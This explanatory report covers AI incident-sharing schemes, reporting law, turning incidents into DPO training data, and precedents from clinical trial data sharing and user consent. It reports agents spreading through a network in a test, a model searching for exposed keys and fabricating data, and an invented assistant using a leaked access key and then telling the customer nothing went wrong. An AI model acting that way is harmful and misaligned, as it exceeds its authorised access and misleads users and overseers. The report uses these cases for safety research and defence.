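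On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Companies rarely hear about each other's near misses of this kind. If they had known about this one, other companies could have looked for the same behaviour in their own tests.

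On 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a system for sharing such reports, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance had formed eight days earlier with about two dozen members and already had more than 120. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the draft for comment. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange that would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, inform affected organisations and look for recurring failures. The exchange could also publish reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks.

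Members would report when an AI system entered someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes a rule aimed at incidents like those in July: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would therefore have to report what its model did even if the model had treated its real environment as a simulation.

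The draft sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary findings, where security and the law allow |
| 90 days | Reports on its progress in fixing the problem |

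Members would also keep the prompts, the agent's actions, its calls to other software, and the permissions and credentials it held. Someone training a model would need these records, although the draft is mainly meant to improve security controls. The draft also covers fewer kinds of incidents than a pool would. Wrong advice about warfarin, for example, involves no break-in or leak, so it doesn't obviously fit any of the listed categories.

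Adobe, Cloudflare, Intel, Visa and Capital One had joined the alliance by the time of the proposal. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also lists vLLM, whose software many deployers use to run open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, so the two companies whose disclosures preceded the proposal had not committed to using it. Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how much policymakers or AI companies would support the guidelines.

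In early September, SAFE was still a proposal with no announced start date. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments, although the same page described it in the present tense as collecting and analysing incidents.

OpenAI, meanwhile, created its own disclosure procedure. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case. However, OpenAI decides what to publish, and a public account is less useful for training than a confidential one that includes the full record.

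### What aviation does differently

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken voluntary reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew since 1976. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how the two systems differ.

NASA runs ASRS and receives the reports, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and pays for the system. NASA cannot punish pilots. Its analysts read each report, phone the reporter if they need more information, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. They also send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, publish a monthly newsletter, and conduct studies for researchers and officials.

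Reporters get confidentiality, and the FAA may not use their reports to punish them except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty for a reporter who broke the rule by accident, hasn't broken one in the past five years and can prove that they filed a report within ten days. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a short commentary from a technology company, calls this immunity, which is too strong a word for a conditional waiver, but it is right that SAFE offers nothing similar. The draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and injured parties intact, so a lawyer suing a member could demand the evidence that SAFE had asked the member to preserve.

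ASRS also separates near misses from accidents. Its protections don't cover accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates using flight recorders and wreckage. SAFE would combine the two, with companies filing both kinds of report through one channel. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. But ASRS depends on people describing their own mistakes, and a pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway has less to fear from reporting than a company whose agent has broken into another firm. A separate channel for individual engineers, pharmacists and support staff might bring in reports of near misses that their employers would prefer to ignore.

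Nobody can calculate how common a problem is from ASRS reports alone, and NASA warns users of the database against trying. The expected number of reports depends on several things:

R = N × p × d × s

The number of reports a deployer files depends on how many conversations its model has, how often the model fails, how often someone notices a failure, and how often they report it. Suppose two deployers each have ten million conversations, and one files 40 reports while the other files 10. The first deployer's model may fail four times as often, or its staff may be four times as likely to notice and report a failure. A deployer that trains its staff to spot near misses will file more reports and so look less safe, even as its safety improves. Deployers can use reports to discover failures, but to estimate how often those failures happen, they need a random sample of conversations or a test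 that they all run in the same way.

A pilot can read two paragraphs about a confusing runway sign and be more careful next time, but post-training needs the situation in enough detail for a model to respond to it. A pool that copied NASA's short, anonymous aviation narratives would therefore help engineers more directly than it would help their models.

### Exchanges between the largest developers

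Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some of this information under an agreement they signed in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists what they may exchange: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning; threats, such as the methods of particular attackers; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

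The agreement explicitly allows members to use the information they receive for training. They may generate synthetic data for fine-tuning "to address known safety gaps", and may also build evaluations and safeguards. This is the closest existing arrangement to a pool of red-team data for post-training. The Frontier Model Forum calls the exchange's first year promising and credits it with concrete safety improvements at member organizations, but gives no examples or measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether it made any model safer.

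An ordinary deployer, such as a pharmacy chain, isn't part of the exchange. The Forum plans to admit other frontier AI companies and distribute safety tools more widely, but the pharmacy chain would probably benefit only from the tools. But a small membership lets each company check who will see the attacks it shares, and the narrow scope keeps out reports that nobody can act on.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without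 government oversight. They are modelling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that its enforcement powers remain undefined.

A standard format for incidents would make reports easier to combine, even if the new body never held any reports itself. But Li Jia reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the new body's first round of assessments probably won't cover Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have little say in standards that could later apply to them.

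The White House ordered an AI information-sharing centre in 2025, but in February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the main laws in Europe and California require reports to governments, and only about severe cases.

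The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if they release the weights. A deployer that modifies one of these models takes on a developer's duties only if the change is very large. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, measured by the computing power used for the modification.

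The provider of an AI system must report serious incidents to national authorities if the law classes the system as high-risk, as it does for many uses in medicine, employment and public services. The report is usually due within 15 days, and sooner after a death. A pharmacy that builds an assistant on open weights and launches it under its own name is normally the provider of that system, even though it didn't train the model. If the pharmacy instead uses another company's high-risk system and identifies a serious incident, it must inform that company first and then the authorities. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

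A serious incident under the Act involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. If the pharmacist corrects the warfarin advice before the customer takes ibuprofen, the Act requires no report. Bieringer and colleagues add that the Act defines incidents by their effects, not by the security weaknesses behind them, so even a mandatory report may omit the weakness, which is what a trainer most needs to know.

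California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury. A company that only runs a downloaded model has no duty to report, although the office must also let members of the public submit reports.

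The Frontier Model Forum argues that governments should limit mandatory reports to clearly defined serious events and leave near misses to voluntary exchanges. Its members would benefit from fewer duties, but the argument has some merit, because officials who received every odd chatbot response could miss the dangerous ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels could work together, drawing on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Neither law sends the prompts and responses to other deployers, so a pool would depend on deployers sharing them voluntarily.

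### From an incident to a training example

Suppose the pharmacy chain lets its assistant order medicines from a supplier. The supplier's system refuses an order because the assistant's account lacks permission, but the error message accidentally includes an employee's access key. The assistant uses the key, places the order and tells the customer that everything went normally. This incident is invented, but it resembles one of those OpenAI disclosed in September, in which a model searched public code for exposed access keys, then fabricated data when it couldn't get what it needed.

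The pharmacy first tells the supplier, which cancels the key. The pharmacy then writes a report containing the conversation, the assistant's hidden instructions, its requests to the supplier, the error message, the model version and the settings. Before sending the report to the pool, it replaces the customer's name, the medicine and the key with invented ones.

Someone at the pool has to check whether each report is new. Open-source software projects show how quickly this work can grow. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how researchers using the same AI tools kept sending the Linux kernel's security team the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Deployers running the same weights would also send many duplicates, so the pool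 would need to group them before asking experts to investigate.

The pool's engineers then try to reproduce the failure, which also keeps the pool from training on a false report. They build an imitation of the supplier's system that returns the same error, but with a fake key, and run the assistant 200 times because its responses vary. The assistant uses the key in 46 runs, or 23%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 29%. Next they change one detail at a time. The pharmacy had told the assistant never to end a conversation until an order had gone through. Without that instruction, the assistant uses the key in only 6 of 200 runs, or 3%.

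The imitation system becomes a test case. A program checks every request the assistant sends, and the assistant fails if any contains the key. Microsoft has released tools that help testers turn findings into repeatable checks like this, including PyRIT and RAMPART (SecurityWeek, *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*). The engineers write 30 variations of the test, with tasks such as hotel bookings and parcel deliveries, and keep ten of them out of training. They also write cases in which the user is entitled to share a key, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every key it sees.

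For the corrected examples, the engineers run the current model on the other 20 variations and collect both good and bad responses. A typical pair looks like this:

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The hidden instructions, the customer's request and the error message containing the fake key |
| Chosen response | Tells the customer that the order failed, and alerts staff to the exposed key without using it |
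| Rejected response | Sends the order again with the key, then tells the customer that everything went normally |

A reviewer checks the pairs, and a trainer then uses them for DPO.

The engineers then repeat the tests. If the assistant never uses the key in another 200 runs of the original case, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because a rate of 3/n gives roughly a 5% chance of no failures in n runs. The ten variations kept out of training matter more, since they test whether the model has learned a general rule. If failures on those fall from 18% to 1% and the assistant still completes nearly all the orders it has permission to place, the training has worked. Other deployers can run the same tests on their own modified models before deciding whether to install the new weights.

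Suppose the pharmacy's lawyers allow it to share only a summary: "An assistant used a supplier's access key without authorisation after an error. The key has been cancelled." Another deployer could build a test from this, but wouldn't know to include the instruction to keep going until the order succeeded. Without that instruction, its assistant might use the key 3% of the time, and a tester who tried 20 runs would have a 54% chance of seeing no failures. The tester could easily conclude that the assistant was safe.

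The summary also leaves out the false statement to the customer. A trainer who relied on the summary might teach the model to stop using other people's keys but not to stop hiding what it has done.

A better compromise is for the pharmacy to share the imitation system instead of the original log. The pharmacy can first check privately that the assistant fails about as often with the imitation as it does with the real records. Other deployers would then receive the instruction, the error and the test, without any real customer, medicine or key. Building the imitation takes skill, though, and a small pharmacy would probably need the pool's engineers to do it at the pharmacy.

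## What did sharing clinical trial data achieve?

Drug companies used to guard patients' records as closely as deployers now guard their logs. Since 2013, rival companies have let outside researchers analyse the records of thousands of trials. Those researchers have published hundreds of papers, some with findings that required data from more than one company. Access is slow, though, and researchers who promise to share data outside the companies' platforms rarely do so when asked. The precedent is encouraging for pooling feedback data to study language models, but much less so for pooling it to train them.

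### Why rival companies opened their records

In 2011, spine surgeons accused researchers funded by Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, of understating the harms of rhBMP-2, a protein that helps bones fuse. Medtronic gave Yale University the patient-level data from all its trials of the product, including unpublished ones, and Yale arranged for two outside teams to analyse them independently. Both teams reported in 2013 that the product had little clinical advantage over a bone graft.

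That arrangement grew into the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018) tell its history in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. Several of them worked for the companies involved. Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014 and agreed to share data from nearly all its drug trials, apart from the earliest safety studies.

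In May 2013, the drug company GSK opened a website for requesting trial data, which became ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR). Novartis, Roche, Sanofi and others later used the same site. The American and European trade associations also adopted joint principles for sharing. According to Bayer's data statement in *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of Damoctocog Alfa Pegol*, these principles cover medicines that both American and European regulators have approved since January 2014. Common rules probably made it easier for companies to decide to share, because a company that opened its records alone would have risked criticism that its rivals avoided.

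The companies also share late. YODA turned down enquiries about trials that had ended less than 18 months earlier, or whose products regulators had not yet approved. By the time outsiders see the records, the drug is usually on sale and the data has lost much of its commercial value. Feedback on a language model is most valuable while people are still using that model, so deployers would have to give up more than drug companies do.

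### One request, from proposal to paper

Vivli, a non-profit, now runs the largest of the three platforms. Suppose a university team wants to know whether older patients bleed more often on newer blood thinners, and needs data from three companies' trials. The team finds the trials in Vivli's public list and fills in a form with its aims, statistical plan, funding and intended journals. One member must be a qualified statistician.

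Vivli describes three stages of review. Its staff check that the form is complete, each company checks whether it can supply the data, and an independent panel or scientific committee judges the proposal's merit. Some companies skip a stage, but the team needs approval from every company and panel involved. The university also signs a data use agreement, which Vivli won't renegotiate because it already negotiated the terms at length with its contributors.

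These agreements are strict. Researchers who use CSDR, for instance, promise in its *Data Sharing Agreement* to use the data only for the agreed purpose and not to download it or try to identify anyone. They must also tell the company and the regulators about any safety concern they find.

Once Vivli completes the agreement, the companies anonymise any files that aren't ready and upload them to a remote workspace. The team can run its analysis there but can't take patients' records away. It must request permission to export its tables and charts, and Vivli's guide (2023) also describes a review before publication. The team may bring in anonymised data from elsewhere if it has the right to use it. This matters for pooling because the platform that YODA first used for Johnson & Johnson's trials made it hard to add outside records, and some researchers had to combine individual records with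 other trials' summary results.

Vivli (2026) tells applicants that the average request takes 5.4 months from submission to access. CSDR's average was 5.5 months, but that figure comes from only four proposals. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes much longer delays. Its researchers asked YODA for three studies in May 2020, before the data was ready, and received them in October 2021. On Vivli they asked for six studies from three companies. Nobody was sure who owned one of the studies, and Vivli referred the researchers to an investigator who no longer had rights to it. Pfizer, which had bought the data, then refused the request for lack of scientific merit.

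Researchers can usually wait five months for data from a trial that ended years ago. A deployer may have replaced its model by then.

### Who may refuse

Yale makes the final decision on requests to YODA. Its reviewers don't know who is asking or who is paying. Johnson & Johnson checks whether the data exists and whether its own staff are already doing a similar analysis, but it can't veto a request. By August 2018, YODA had received 100 requests for the company's data and rejected none, although it sent 36 back for revision.

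Law, Couturier and colleagues (2023) note in *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's "Consultation on proposals for legislative changes"* that companies can refuse requests for their data on CSDR and Vivli. Many companies seem willing to share data only if they can refuse requests, which may help to explain why Vivli has 59 contributors while YODA's data comes mostly from one company.

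Vivli (2026) publishes a list of refused data requests with each company's reasons. In the April 2026 version, the largest category, with more than 70 entries, is legal, contractual or consent limits on the data. Companies refused 25 requests because they competed with the companies' own publication plans, and another 15 citing a conflict of interest or competitive risk. They cited the risk that someone could identify a patient in only ten. These counts leave out requests that companies refused only in part. They may also understate privacy concerns, because companies can choose not to list trials that pose a privacy risk. Even so, rivalry could be as large an obstacle for a feedback pool as confidentiality.

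Bayer says in its data statement that it takes no part in the independent panel's decisions, but according to Vivli's list, it refused three requests that competed with its publication plans. Both can be true, because a company checks a request itself before the panel sees it.

One project on the list, which aimed to identify the patients who benefit most from treatment, received four different answers. GSK refused to share data from 71 studies because it considered the aim commercial or connected with litigation. Bayer thought its data unsuitable, AstraZeneca cited legal or consent limits on one study, and Duke University hadn't collected the necessary information. If every deployer could veto requests to a feedback pool, researchers would often get a sample with similar gaps, which would depend on each company's legal decisions.

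### What researchers have produced

By 1 October 2026, Vivli listed 8,711 studies from 59 contributors and had received 2,233 requests (Vivli, 2026). It counted 1,054 as approved, 281 as denied and 865 as withdrawn, but these categories overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Researchers had produced 646 publications. One project can lead to several papers, so dividing publications by approvals doesn't give a success rate.

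Use of Vivli has grown quickly. By November 2022, it had received about 621 requests, approved 342 and denied 62, according to Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022). Approvals have since tripled, but denials have more than quadrupled.

CSDR publishes figures for each stage, which makes it easier to see where projects fail. *Metrics* (2024) counts 757 proposals by April 2024. The independent panel approved 484 of them, researchers and companies signed agreements for 384, and 129 had led to a publication. Some of the rest were still in progress. Companies on the same site differed in how much they would share. When researchers asked about trials that weren't on the public list, GSK agreed to make 71% available and Eisai 9%.

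YODA had approved 431 proposals by January 2025, which had led to 157 publications, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), an interview with two of the people who run YODA. In the early years, many researchers treated the data as a side project. Of the first 82 projects to get access to Johnson & Johnson data, 19 stopped because the researchers lacked time or statistical skill, and only 11 had published by August 2018. YODA now checks every year whether each team is still working on its project.

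Data-sharing platforms also often waste effort preparing data that nobody uses. Ross and colleagues report that researchers had requested 68% of the trials on YODA's list, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepared their data in advance. They attribute the difference to YODA's practice of waiting for a request before removing identifying details. The comparison is biased in YODA's favor, because it started with the trials most likely to interest researchers and added others when somebody asked for them. The practice still makes sense for a feedback pool. Deployers could publish descriptions of their logs and clean only the parts that someone has a good reason to study.

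Easier access seems to attract many more users. *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data* reports 1,506 requests in about five and a half years for the early data from one Alzheimer's trial and a companion study. The organisers approved 92% of them and let people download the files, including brain scans. Vivli has received only about 50% more requests, though it offers data from thousands of studies. The Alzheimer's data is unusually rich, so ease of access probably explains only part of the difference.

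### A finding that needed many companies' data

*Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials* (Chhetri, Modi and colleagues, 2026) used Vivli and YODA to combine the records of 20,806 people with advanced cancer from 39 trials. Women had a 21% lower risk of death than men during the trials, but a 12% higher risk of severe side effects. The researchers estimated both differences within each trial, adjusting where possible for age, race, weight and general health, and then averaged the results across trials with a random-effects model.

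Cancer registries had already suggested that women survive longer than men. The trial records added data on side effects in the same patients, which published papers rarely provide. Chhetri and colleagues cite a review of 89,221 cancer trials, of which only 472 reported any results by sex and 44 of those compared side effects. A single trial would also have been a poor guide. The researchers estimate that in a new trial, women's risk of death could be anywhere from 44% lower than men's to 11% higher.

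The sample leaves out most of the relevant trials. Chhetri and colleagues started with the 203 trials that supported US approvals of drugs for solid tumours between 2011 and 2021. Outside researchers could not get individual patient records for 133 of them. The two platforms supplied records for 60, of which 39 were suitable.

Nobody seems to have measured how many patients received better treatment because of these platforms. Clinical Research News reports that 70% of the secondary analyses on Vivli were intended to develop clinical tools and decision aids, while only 4% were intended for clinical guidelines, which influence doctors more directly. The number of papers is a reasonable measure of whether researchers use the data, but weak evidence of whether it makes medicine safer.

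### Who pays

Johnson & Johnson and YODA's other partners have paid for everything, so researchers pay nothing. Ross and colleagues doubt that this can last if smaller companies and universities are to take part. Preparing the data also takes a lot of work. When one researcher asked for all 123 trials then on YODA's list, YODA estimated that preparing them would take more than six months, and the researcher settled for those that were ready.

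Vivli passes some of the cost on to users. Its standard workspace is free for a year and then costs $12 a day. Its most powerful workspace costs $280 a day, or about $102,000 a year, and has four graphics processors with 64 gigabytes of memory in total. That is ample for most medical statistics, but fully training a model with eight billion parameters usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes. A feedback pool that trained models in a secure workspace would therefore need much more expensive equipment.

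### Promises and practice

Medicine's record of sharing trial data is worse outside the platforms. *Data Sharing for Pediatric Clinical Trials* (Narang, Ouvina and colleagues, 2023) examined publications from 213 children's trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers said that data was available for 62 of the trials, but only seven provided individual records that other people could readily access. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers said they would share data from 371 of 600 highly cited trials, but other people could already get it for only 16. Only one of those 16 was among the 303 trials funded by industry alone.

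These audits don't count refusals. Many of the researchers had told readers to apply to a company or repository, which is how controlled access is meant to work. A better test is to ask for the data. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Gabelica and colleagues, who asked the researchers behind 1,792 papers for data they had offered on reasonable request. Only 6.9% supplied it in a usable form. Law and colleagues cite an audit of 89 trials whose researchers had said they would deposit individual records in a repository. Only 17 had done so.

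In January 2016, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors proposed requiring researchers to share the records behind their clinical trial results within six months of publication. The rule it adopted in July 2018 was much weaker. It requires only a statement about data sharing, in which researchers can decline to share. Since January 2019, researchers have also had to include a sharing plan when they register a new trial.

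The rules have changed what researchers write about sharing data. Chen and colleagues found that 7.7% of studies that started in 2018 had registered an intention to share, compared with 10.8% of those that started in 2019 and 13.7% of those that started in 2023. There is less evidence that the rules have improved access. Narang and colleagues found no clear difference in declared data availability between journals that say they follow the editors' recommendations and those that don't.

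NIH's rule is broader. Since January 2023, researchers who apply for NIH funding have had to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, and NIH expects them to follow it. The audit of children's trials can't show whether the rule works, because it covers grants that ended between 2017 and 2019.

Stronger requirements can increase sharing. Law and colleagues cite a study that compared early drafts of medical papers with the published versions. In journals that require open data, the share of papers with openly available data rose from 33% to 61% from draft to publication. In other journals, it rose only from 20% to 22%. A journal can refuse to publish a paper until the data is available, while an author who has already published has little to lose by ignoring an emailed request for data. The operator of a feedback pool would have similar leverage if it withheld its results from members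 until they contributed.

Missing data can also change the answer. In *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, Zou, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) studied a hormone that some fertility clinics put into the womb before transferring an embryo. Several earlier reviews had found that it helped. The researchers identified 28 eligible reports and emailed the investigators repeatedly, but obtained individual data for only seven. For 15 of the others, nobody replied.

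In the records that Zou and colleagues could check, the hormone made no difference to live births. The odds of a live birth with the hormone were 0.99 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.83 to 1.19). For pregnancy, the hormone had almost no effect in trials whose investigators shared their data, but appeared to raise the odds by 87% in the other trials. None of the 14 unshared trials with a full published report met the researchers' criteria for trustworthiness, often because they hadn't been registered in advance. The comparison isn't quite fair, since investigators who shared their data could explain oddities before the researchers decided whether to include the data. But the result is a good argument for checking individual records instead of averaging published claims.

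The investigators who did not share their trial data had less reliable data, so leaving them out probably made the pooled result more accurate. A pool of deployers' feedback data may differ, because the deployers who stay out may be those with embarrassing records.

### How far does the comparison hold?

A clinical trial's protocol sets out in advance who may join, what treatment they will get and what the staff will record. YODA had protocols for 95% of the Johnson & Johnson trials on its list, so outsiders could see what the data meant. Deployers collect logs without such a plan. The nearest substitutes are the hidden instructions, model version and settings behind each response.

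Defining outcomes is a bigger problem. Zou and colleagues could define a live birth as the birth of a living baby after 20 weeks of pregnancy and check each trial's records against that definition, but a thumbs-down has no agreed meaning. Deployers could fix this for a few serious outcomes, for example by having pharmacists mark dangerous advice. They would also need a common data format. Even trials from a single company, Medtronic, used different formats, so researchers had to recode the data before combining the results.

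Clinical trial staff follow enrolled participants whether or not they are satisfied. Deployers hear mostly from users who click a feedback button, and may not know whether two conversations came from the same person. But a deployer can easily assign users at random to two versions of a model and have results within days, while a drug company would need years to produce the equivalent. Records from these tests would resemble trial data much more closely than ordinary logs do.

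Medicine also has a regulator, which requires companies to run trials before they can sell a drug and to report the safety problems that outside researchers find. Public records of trials and approvals are just as useful. They let Chhetri and colleagues list all 203 trials and see that 133 were missing. There is no comparable list of the organisations that run a given open-weight model, so nobody could calculate what share of the evidence a feedback pool had collected.

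These differences make feedback harder to interpret, but deployers could reduce them with enough effort. They would find it harder to change how the data is used. The team studying blood thinners takes an estimate and an interval out of the workspace, but the patients' records stay there and the team's access expires. When Medtronic's data went directly to researchers, those who abandoned their projects had to certify that they had destroyed their copies. A trainer who uses feedback produces new weights, which may reproduce parts of the conversations. If a deployer later withdrew its records, the trainer could retrain the model without them at considerable expense, but couldn't recall copies of the earlier weights.

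Vivli already treats this as a serious risk. Its scoring system for AI projects, the *AI ML Framework*, adds two points of risk for ordinary neural networks and ten for generative models, partly because of concern that they may "contain" data. Vivli's requirements for AI allow researchers to export only traditional machine-learning models, such as random forests, so a language model trained in the workspace would have to stay there.

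A feedback pool could copy these platforms almost exactly if it were used to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice about drug interactions, since only counts and test results would need to leave the workspace. If it were used to train a model for other people to use, the model's weights would have to leave too, which medicine's largest sharing platform doesn't permit.

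## Have users agreed to such sharing?

Most users haven't agreed to this kind of sharing. Many chatbot users have accepted terms, often without reading them, that let the operator train on their conversations. Those terms don't allow other companies to study the conversations or release a model trained on them. A pool would need separate permission, and a European pharmacy would usually need its customers' explicit consent to share their conversations, because they concern the customers' health.

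### How medicine asks

Medical researchers use several forms of consent. With specific consent, a patient agrees to one study after hearing what it involves. With broad consent, a patient agrees to future studies of a general kind, usually overseen by a committee. About half a million people gave similar consent when they joined UK Biobank, a store of health records and blood samples. With dynamic consent, participants can use a website to see each proposed use of their data and change their choices.

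An ethics board can also waive consent. Under the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research in the United States, the board must find that the risk is minimal, that researchers couldn't practicably do the study if they had to ask for consent, and that the waiver won't harm patients' rights or welfare.

| Form | What the patient agrees to | What a chat service would have to do |
|---|---|---|
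| Specific | One described study | Ask about one test or training run, and name everyone who will receive the conversation |
| Broad | Future studies of a general kind | Describe the pool and its limits, pay for an oversight committee, and ask again if the purpose changes |
| Dynamic | Each use, with the right to change their mind | Give users accounts, show them every use, and pass each change on to every member |
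| Waiver | Nothing, because a board decides | Find an independent board and prove that asking is impracticable |

Specific consent is the clearest, but a pool's operator doesn't know in advance which failures it will find. Narrow wording can also block useful work years later, which may explain some of the refusals on Vivli's list. Broad consent avoids these problems, provided someone independent decides which uses fit what people agreed to.

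Dynamic consent suits a chat service better than a hospital because the service can ask people for consent while they are using it. But people who get too many requests stop reading them, and a service without accounts, such as compar:IA, cannot identify the same person later to ask again.

A waiver of consent would be hard to justify for new conversations, because a company that can show users a pop-up about new terms can hardly claim that asking for their consent is impracticable. The case is stronger for old logs from customers who have left. Even then, the Common Rule bars a review board from waiving consent for anyone who has already refused broad consent.

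### What chat services tell people

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyses 28 documents from six American developers. It covers policies from May 2025 and a change that Anthropic announced that August. All six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

| Service | Can consumers opt out of training? | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
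| Amazon Nova | Not specified | Some indefinitely |
| Anthropic's Claude | Yes | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google's Gemini | Yes, though the route is unclear | 18 months by default; three years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |
| Meta AI | Not specified | Some indefinitely |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Deletes most chats periodically |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Yes | Some indefinitely |

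These terms change often, and some have probably changed since. They are also hard to follow. King and colleagues needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that such policies are unusually long, vague and written at a college reading level.

Only Microsoft told users that it removes names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Other developers may do so without mentioning it in their policies. King and colleagues also cite an investigation in which contractors reviewing Meta's chats said they routinely saw identifying information, and reporters identified at least one person from the material.

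Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if the user had opted in or the chat had been flagged for breaking its rules. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training, after which they had to make a choice to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user turns the setting off. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is a better guide to how many users will share their chats, because people tend to leave default settings alone.

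The terms for feedback matter more to a pool, and users are less likely to notice them. According to a copy of Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training*, when someone clicks a thumbs icon in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. The company unlinks the feedback from the user's ID and may then train on it. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that a version of the clause was still in the privacy policy dated 10 September 2026. If the pharmacy used similar terms, a customer who clicked thumbs-down on the ibuprofen answer would also share the question about antidepressants they had asked ten messages earlier.

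### Customers, businesses, raters and relatives

Business customers get better terms than consumers. OpenAI doesn't train on organisations' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic excluded commercial customers from its 2025 change, including those who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Companies that host open-weight models compete on similar promises. Fireworks, for instance, said in its 2025 documentation that it didn't log prompts to open models unless customers opted in.

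The developer of an open-weight model may still collect chats through its own app. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) recorded that DeepSeek trained on its users' input by default. But a pharmacy that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything.

The pharmacy's contract with a host protects the pharmacy, but its customers haven't signed that contract. They depend on the pharmacy's own privacy notice, and the pharmacy can't consent on their behalf to pooling their feedback.

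Paid raters are the easiest to ask for consent, because the pool's members can explain the sharing before the raters start work. Recruited participants can even agree to publication, as the professionals in Anthropic's Interviewer release did. Employees' consent is harder to rely on in Europe, where regulators doubt that people can freely refuse a request from their employer.

Nobody asks for consent from the people whom users mention in conversations. A customer may ask about ibuprofen because their mother takes warfarin, and the mother has never seen the pharmacy's terms. Anthropic publishes a separate "Non-User Privacy Policy", but a person who doesn't know that a relative mentioned them has no reason to look for it or to opt out. The pharmacy should remove everything about the mother that isn't needed for the test, which is nearly everything except the two drugs.

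### What European law requires

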